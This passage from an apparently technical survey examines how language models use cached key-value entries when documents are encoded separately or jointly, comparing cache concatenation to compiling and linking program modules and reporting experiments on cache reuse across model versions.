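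Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found even stronger reliance on stored results. In a typical test, a policy allows customers to cancel an order only while its status is "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" but recomputed only the cache entries of the status. The models still allowed the cancellation. When Li recomputed everything after the status, the models correctly refused, so the decision depended on the cache entries of later tokens.

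Those tokens held more than a copy of the status. Li changed one word in the rule so that the same status led to the opposite decision. Copying the later tokens' entries from the changed text reversed the decision almost completely, while copying only the changed word's entries had no effect. The eight most influential tokens, often punctuation marks or line breaks, accounted for 74% to 79% of the effect, and eight random tokens for less than 4%. When Li gave a model entries from a text with the opposite conclusion, its decision matched them even though they contradicted the status in its prompt.

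The difference may arise because some prompts indicate early what information the model will need. An exam question comes before its answer choices, and a policy specifies which decision depends on the status. In the list experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model likewise checked items in advance only if the question came first. The programs with four variables don't indicate which value the question will be about. Another possible reason is that some of the influential tokens in the policy tests belong to the customer's request, where late binding would allow the model to combine information.

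When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning step by step before deciding, recomputing the status alone corrected its decision, because the model read the status again while reasoning. Without the reasoning, the same change had no effect. A stored conclusion may therefore matter less to models that reason at length before they answer.

### From one prompt to separate documents

In all of these experiments, the model read the text in one pass, and most of the texts were only a few lines long. Zhou and colleagues used prompts made up of records, which are closer to the case of several documents. In one record, Mike Mignola is the creator of the character Abe Sapien. In others, Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Stanton. If the model is asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records, it should answer Dark Horse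 Comics.

The researchers hid the old record about the creator from the question but kept the later records' cache entries, which the model had computed while the old record was visible. They then either moved these entries to new positions unchanged or recomputed them with the old record hidden. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 such questions about the past.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Old record hidden | Later entries moved | Later entries rebuilt |
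|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88 | 74 | 74 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86 | 80 | 81 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 82 | 82 | 45 |

Unmodified models therefore use information about one record that is stored in the entries of others. Encoding the records separately would remove this information, just as rebuilding did. But the information may again be mostly an address, which points to the answer in the text. In a related test, the researchers deleted the old record and processed the remaining text again. Nearly all of the additional loss occurred on questions whose answer still appeared in the visible text. The stored information seems to have helped the models choose between visible names, and to have helped little when the right name was gone.

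The stored information could also lower accuracy. When the question was about the current creator, rebuilding the entries without the old record raised accuracy from 86% to 94% in Qwen3-4B and from 84% to 96% in Qwen3-32B.

Li tested separate encoding directly, using decisions that depended on two linked facts. One line defined which setting was relevant, and another gave the value of that setting. When both lines were in the same separately encoded block, Llama-3.1-8B made the same decision as under joint encoding in 76% of cases. When they were in different blocks, agreement fell to 46%. Splitting two independent facts in the same way lowered agreement by only 4 percentage points. Both tests added a block boundary, so the boundary can't explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that missing information causes part of the loss, though it comes from one model and 80 cases.

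The experiments with programs suggest why references are vulnerable. If a model encoded a = b + 1 separately from the line that defines b, the entry for "b" would resemble that of a variable with no value. When the entry was overwritten to look like that, the untrained model kept only about a quarter of its correct answers. The same might happen when one document mentions "the method described above" and the description is in another. A model that rarely reads the payload could do without it, but the question's tokens could fail to find the right passage if the address were lost.

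Many retrieved documents never refer to one another. The second passage, about Ronaldo's goals, does not mention Messi. In the programs, the cache for a line held almost nothing recoverable about variables that the line did not name. If prose works the same way, the cache for the second passage would probably not contain Messi's total or a comparison between the two players. But programs are more regular than prose, and two passages about World Cup goals are related even without an explicit reference. None of these experiments tested for a stored comparison between two such facts.

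## Whether the model can be treated as a program made of modules

The term "late binding" comes from programming, and joining caches resembles building a large program from separately prepared modules. If each document's cache worked like such a module, engineers could add, remove or repair it without changing the others.

### Compiling files separately and linking them

A small program in three Python files can answer the question about World Cup goals:

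```python
# messi.py
name = "Lionel Messi"
goals = 13

# ronaldo.py
name = "Cristiano Ronaldo"
goals = 8

# question.py
import messi, ronaldo

def top_scorer(a, b):
    return a.name if a.goals > b.goals else b.name

print(top_scorer(messi, ronaldo))
```

Python compiles each file separately, translating the text into simpler instructions, and keeps the compiled version of an imported file for the next run. The compiled `question.py` contains neither total. Python looks up `a.goals` only while the program runs, when `a` stands for a particular player, which is called late binding.

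In languages such as C, a program called a linker joins the compiled files. It adjusts the memory addresses inside each file to match the file's place in the finished program. Where one file refers to something that another file defines, the linker fills in the address of the definition. If the definition is missing, the linker stops with an error.

Some compilers can also process all the files together and do some of the program's computation in advance. Both totals are fixed here, so such a compiler could reduce the whole program to `print("Lionel Messi")`.

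| Programming | Language model |
|---|---|
| source file | document |
| compiling one file | encoding one document alone |
| compiled file | the document's cache |
| shifting addresses | position correction |
| filling in references between files | no counterpart in a concatenated cache |
| looking up `a.goals` while the program runs | the question's tokens attending to the caches |
| compiling all files together and working out results | joint encoding with advance computation |

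So concatenation joins the caches as a linker joins modules, but nothing connects a reference in one document to its target in another before the question arrives. If a reference stays unresolved, the model still produces an answer and gives no error message.

Compiling files together may change the compiled code a great deal, but it must not change what the program prints. By the same standard, a change in the model's answers would be evidence against treating it as a program made of modules, but KV deviation alone is not.

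### Three requirements

A program made of modules has at least these properties:

- **A part works the same whatever surrounds it.** Importing a third player's file doesn't change the value of `messi.goals`.
- **Parts meet at a stable interface.** An interface is an agreed form in which one part can use another. Here, every player's file defines `name` and `goals`, and `top_scorer` works with any file that does.
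- **A faulty part can be replaced alone.** If Ronaldo's total is wrong, a programmer corrects `ronaldo.py` and leaves the other files as they are.

The transformer design doesn't rule out treating the model as a program made of modules. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers, and Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. A RASP program specifies which tokens each step reads, so one can work out before any experiment whether separate encoding would change the answer.

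A trained model has no program text, and its attention is less tidy. Dhayalkar argues that attention comes close to a clean lookup when the keys for different roles point in nearly perpendicular directions and most of the weight goes to a few tokens. In real models the keys overlap, and one head often does several jobs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained model meets the three requirements.

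### The same document among different neighbours

In a concatenated cache, a document's stored keys and values are the same, apart from their rotation, whichever documents surround it, but its effect on the answer still depends on those documents. With the same answer-bearing document, Qwen3-8B kept 82% of the selected API requests when the surrounding text was prose from *Walden* and none when it was descriptions of other APIs.

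Attention may be partly responsible. Its weights sum to one, so every added document takes some weight from the others, whereas an unused Python file takes nothing from the rest of the program. But documents also compete for weight when they are encoded jointly, and the model answered all of these questions in that setting. The competition must therefore do more harm when the caches come from separate passes.

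The order of the documents matters too. When Peng and colleagues moved the document containing the answer to just before the question, without recomputing anything, the share of questions answered rose significantly in three of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 9 to 17 percentage points. This is weak evidence about joining, however, because order also matters under joint encoding. After a similar move, joint encoding answered 79% to 98% of the questions it had answered in the original order.

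So the first requirement fails if "works the same" refers to a document's effect on the answer. A defender of modules could reply that the documents are sound and the lookup is at fault, because the question's tokens attend to the wrong place. If so, repairing the lookup should help a lot, and repairing the right document should help little.

### Restoring one document or all the others

Peng and colleagues tested the third requirement directly. They started from a concatenated cache with similar passages around the answer and replaced the keys and values of chosen documents with those from joint encoding. The table gives, for two of their three models, the share of selected questions the model answered after this replacement. With joint encoding of the whole context, the models answer all of them.

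| Dataset and model | Nothing restored | Answer-bearing document | Most similar other document | All other documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B | .53 | .61 | .54 | .79 |
| LoCoMo, Mistral-7B | .72 | .61 | .78 | .64 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B | .15 | .18 | .15 | .71 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral-7B | .18 | .46 | .17 | .66 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | .27 | .31 | .25 | .80 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | .25 | .55 | .24 | .71 |
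| Gorilla, Qwen3-8B | .00 | .02 | .01 | .43 |
| Gorilla, Mistral-7B | .06 | .32 | .06 | .53 |

In all 12 combinations, restoring all the other documents gave a higher score than restoring the one with the answer, and the difference was significant in 11. Restoring a single other document, either the most similar one or a random one, made a significant difference in only 2 of 24 cases.

In a modular program, one would expect the reverse. Correcting the one document that contains the answer should repair the program, and correcting thirty irrelevant documents should do nothing. Restoring the supposedly correct state sometimes even lowered the score. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from .81 to .71 when the conversation session containing the answer was restored.

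The weak effect of single documents makes sense if many small disturbances add up. Peng and colleagues describe this with the odds of failure, the ratio of lost answers to kept ones. With $R$ for the share kept, each separately encoded document $j$ other than the answer-bearing one adds a weight $w_j$:

$$\frac{1-R}{R} = c_0 + \sum_j w_j$$

Here $c_0$ is what remains once all of these documents are restored. For Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open, the odds against keeping an answer are .85/.15 = 5.67 with nothing restored and .29/.71 = 0.41 with all 29 other passages restored, so each unrestored passage adds about 0.18. Restoring one passage lowers the odds to 5.49, which raises the share of answers kept only from 15.0% to 15.4%. Restoring 16 should raise it to 27%. The measured share was 32%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 40%. A straight line between the two end points would predict 46%.

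With 16 passages restored, the formula agreed with the measurements in all six tests on general-knowledge questions, while the straight line agreed in only one. With 24 restored, the formula's predictions were too low in three of the six. The formula is a rough description, but it explains why there is no single faulty part.

These results fit the defender's reply about the lookup quite well. Each separately encoded passage draws the model slightly away from the right passage, and the effects accumulate. But this means the lookup depends on how all the documents were encoded, so an engineer can't fix it by replacing one part.

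### A correct part that fits badly

The next experiment is harder to reconcile with modules. Peng and colleagues repaired the document containing the answer either by inserting its jointly encoded keys and values, as before, or by having the model process it again in its place, so that its tokens attended to the separately encoded caches of the documents before it. They compared the two repairs on 30 to 40 questions in each of seven combinations. The last column gives the results of inserting the jointly encoded keys and values and also restoring all earlier documents.

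| Dataset and model | No repair | Inserted | Recomputed | Inserted, earlier documents restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B | .15 | .15 | .53 | .55 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | .20 | .20 | .33 | .43 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral-7B | .23 | .42 | .62 | .55 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | .35 | .30 | .50 | .45 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | .25 | .50 | .65 | .65 |
| Gorilla, Qwen3-8B | .00 | .05 | .25 | .45 |
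| Gorilla, Mistral-7B | .05 | .38 | .55 | .60 |

Recomputing beat inserting in all seven comparisons, by .13 to .38. Every difference was significant, and four remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Recomputing did better on 60 of the 270 questions and worse on 4.

The inserted state is exactly what joint encoding produces. The recomputed state still differed from it by 23% to 30%, compared with 34% to 45% for the unrepaired state. So the recomputed state worked better than the inserted one despite being further from joint encoding. Missing information cannot explain why the inserted state did worse, because that state includes everything the document's tokens would normally take from earlier documents.

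Peng and colleagues attribute the result to what they call contextual compatibility. The question's tokens attend to the document that contains the answer together with its neighbours. The recomputed state comes from a pass over the same caches that surround it, while the inserted state comes from a pass over different ones. If this explanation is right, the inserted state should do better when its original neighbours are restored too. In results pooled over the seven combinations, inserting it raised the score by 11 percentage points among separately encoded neighbours and by 25 points when the researchers had restored all earlier documents.

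This result is stronger evidence against interchangeable parts than the first experiment's. A part is interchangeable if one can judge it alone and then use it in any machine of the right type. Here, a part that exactly meets the original specification does worse than one fitted to its faulty neighbours.

The inserted state by itself raised Mistral-7B's score by 20 to 33 points, but it changed the other two models' scores by at most 5 points in either direction. Peng and colleagues also cite two studies that found almost no difference between copying and recomputing. In one, the old and new texts differed by at most six tokens, and in the other, the copied part made up most of the prompt. In both, the copied states had neighbours much like their original ones, so the compatibility explanation may apply only where the neighbours remain separately encoded.

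### Removing an outdated record

A record can also be hard to replace because other text depends on it. Zhou and colleagues gave eight models a record with a duration of 12 hours, followed by an update that changed the number to 18 and included an instruction to use the earlier unit. They then asked for the current duration, with the old record hidden from the question. Hiding the record strengthened all eight models' preference for the new value over the old one, but six gave fewer complete answers. The Qwen3 models left out the unit or wrote "units", and Llama-3.2-3B sometimes gave the wrong unit. The Gemma models mostly stated the right quantity but then kept generating text. When the researchers hid only the old number, every model answered all 60 questions completely.

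A linker would have reported the missing unit, but the model gives no warning when the reference fails. The strength of the model's preference for the new number doesn't indicate the failure either.

### One version of a model reading another's cache

The format of a cache is an interface between the pass that writes it and the pass that reads it. Normally, the same model does both. Having one version of a model write the cache and another read it tests whether the two versions share that format.

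Shi and colleagues had other versions of Qwen3-8B read the whole prompt in one pass, then had Qwen3-8B answer from the caches those versions produced. The models had the same architecture and tokenization and differed only in their weights. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version that wrote the cache | HotpotQA | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | .559 | .417 |
| The base model, before post-training | .484 | .353 |
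| A version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 | .527 | .410 |

The answers got somewhat worse but remained usable. The researchers then encoded documents separately, corrected their positions, and compared caches from a related version of the model with the model's own. Over six pairs of versions and three sets of questions, using the related version's caches lowered F1 by only .008 on average and by at most .035.

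The result was quite different when Qwen3-30B-A3B read caches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has the same architecture but comes from a different pretraining run. F1 fell by .17 to .21 with position correction alone, and by up to .32 with some of the repairs. Having caches of the same shape is therefore not enough for one model to use another's. Related versions seem to have caches of a common form because they share training, but later training may not preserve it.

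The trained wrappers of *KV Packet* depend on finer details of that form. When a related version of the model produced the caches, scores fell significantly in 12 of 18 tests, by up to .146. The answers were still fluent but contained false facts, such as the wrong actress. Training new wrappers on the related version's caches eliminated the drop and took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Wrappers trained on a third version's caches eliminated only part of the drop.

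Larger and newer models give equally mixed results. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models their predecessors' caches. The models had to find the value for a given key among many records in a 32,000-token text. The last column gives the share of questions that the new model answered correctly with its own cache but incorrectly with the old one.

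| Update | Correct, own cache | Correct, old cache | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86% | 91% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55% | 13% | 78% |

The third row shows why total accuracy can mislead. The old cache improved the overall score but also turned 13 of the new model's 49 correct answers into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also found both gains and losses. Qwen3-8B fell from 84% to 76% when it read its base model's cache, while Qwen3.8-27B rose from 73% to 83% with a cache from Qwen3.6-27B.

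The caches passed through this interface also carry more than the content of the documents. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has had no training to follow instructions, usually repeated the question and got no answers right. When it read a cache from the trained version, it gave the requested value in 91% of cases at 2,000 tokens, although its own weights were unchanged. The cached text included the instruction to return only the value, so the cache evidently carried the trained version's response to that instruction along with the records. In the Python example, this is as if importing `messi.py` changed how `question.py` formats its output.

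Models with different architectures don't share this interface. Their layer counts and vector sizes may differ, and *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) notes that one model can't directly use another's cache in that case. One existing method, Cache-to-Cache, trains a separate network to convert the information.

So there is an interface of sorts between a cache and the model that reads it, at least when related versions of a model write and read the cache. But this does not make the documents inside the cache independent. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, and in the table for Qwen3-8B, the version that wrote the cache had read the whole text together.

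### What the modular description predicts

Treating the model as a program can still be useful even if it meets the requirements only partly. One argument is that this description predicts which questions the model can still answer when caches are computed separately. It implies that facts should stay in the same document if they refer to each other but can otherwise be separated. Li's test with Llama-3.1-8B fits this, since splitting two linked facts between blocks changed far more decisions than splitting two independent ones.

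Peng and colleagues obtained more exact predictions by treating the search for the right document and the reading of it as separate steps. They let a retriever, a program that ranks documents by relevance, choose one document, moved it to the place just before the question, and recomputed it there. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of the answers when the retriever had chosen the right document and 12% when it had not. A second retriever, BM25, which matches words, chose the right document for only 23% of the questions. If the two steps are independent, the model should keep

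$$0.23 \times 0.93 + 0.77 \times 0.12 \approx 0.31$$

of the answers. It kept 32%, and similar predictions fell within the margin of error in all nine combinations tested.

The description also helps in choosing which tokens to recompute. On general-knowledge questions and API requests, when only 5% of the tokens could be recomputed, recomputing the whole document that contained the answer kept 10 to 49 percentage points more answers than recomputing scattered tokens. At 10%, the advantage was significant in only four of nine combinations, and on long conversations the three smaller models gained nothing from this approach.

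The recomputed state depends on the earlier documents, so this advantage doesn't show that the document is self-contained. The benefit over no repair also grew with the number of earlier documents. It averaged 13 points when the document containing the answer was in the first third of the prompt and 47 points when it was in the last third.

Tracking dependencies between records can also help. Zhou and colleagues used stories in which people carry objects around. At 32,000 tokens, hiding all but each person's last movement reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on where objects had been earlier from 40% to 15%. Accuracy was 39% when they instead kept every movement needed to work out an object's path, using a rule that doesn't look at the question. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Programmers do much the same when they check which other files use a file before deleting it.

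### Tolerance as a rival explanation

The most serious objection is that a model could answer correctly from a concatenated cache without having anything like modules, because it might just tolerate the damage. A model chooses the next token by scoring every candidate, and if the right one leads by 4 points, a disturbance that reduces that lead by 3 doesn't change the answer.

Tao and colleagues measured these leads for Flash-0731 reading its predecessor's cache at 4,000 tokens. At one late layer, the squared difference in the attention output was about half the squared size of the normal output. The difference fell to 27% once the layer added this output to the token's vector, which also holds the results of earlier layers. The right answer's lead typically fell by one point, yet accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.7%, because the old cache corrected 14 answers and spoiled only 6. The old cache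 was not equivalent to the model's own, but many answers stayed right because their lead had been large enough.

Redundancy could have a similar effect. Models kept most of their remaining benefit after SnapKV dropped half of the tokens in a concatenated cache, so the tokens it kept may carry much of the same information as those it dropped. This would make the cache less modular, because correcting a fact in one entry leaves the old version in the others, as when Li changed an order's status and the models still decided by the old one.

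Tolerance of damage also explains some of the pattern that seems to favour modules, because damage can spoil the answer to a multi-hop question at more than one step.

The two explanations differ on what determines whether an answer stays correct. If the model merely tolerates damage, the main factor should be the amount of damage, wherever it occurs. This fits the steady build-up of failures in the tests by Peng and colleagues. If the modular description is right, the main factor should be whether a fact needed to answer the question depends on another document, and Li's comparison of linked and independent facts is consistent with this.

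A more direct test would start from a jointly encoded cache and add errors the same size as the KV deviation at each layer. The errors would include the offset that a document's tokens share, but would be unrelated to the content of other documents. If the model then failed on the same questions as it does with a concatenated cache, its tolerance for errors would be enough to explain which questions it can still answer with that cache. If it still answered the questions whose facts depend on each other, the missing links between documents would have to be the reason it fails on them with a concatenated cache.
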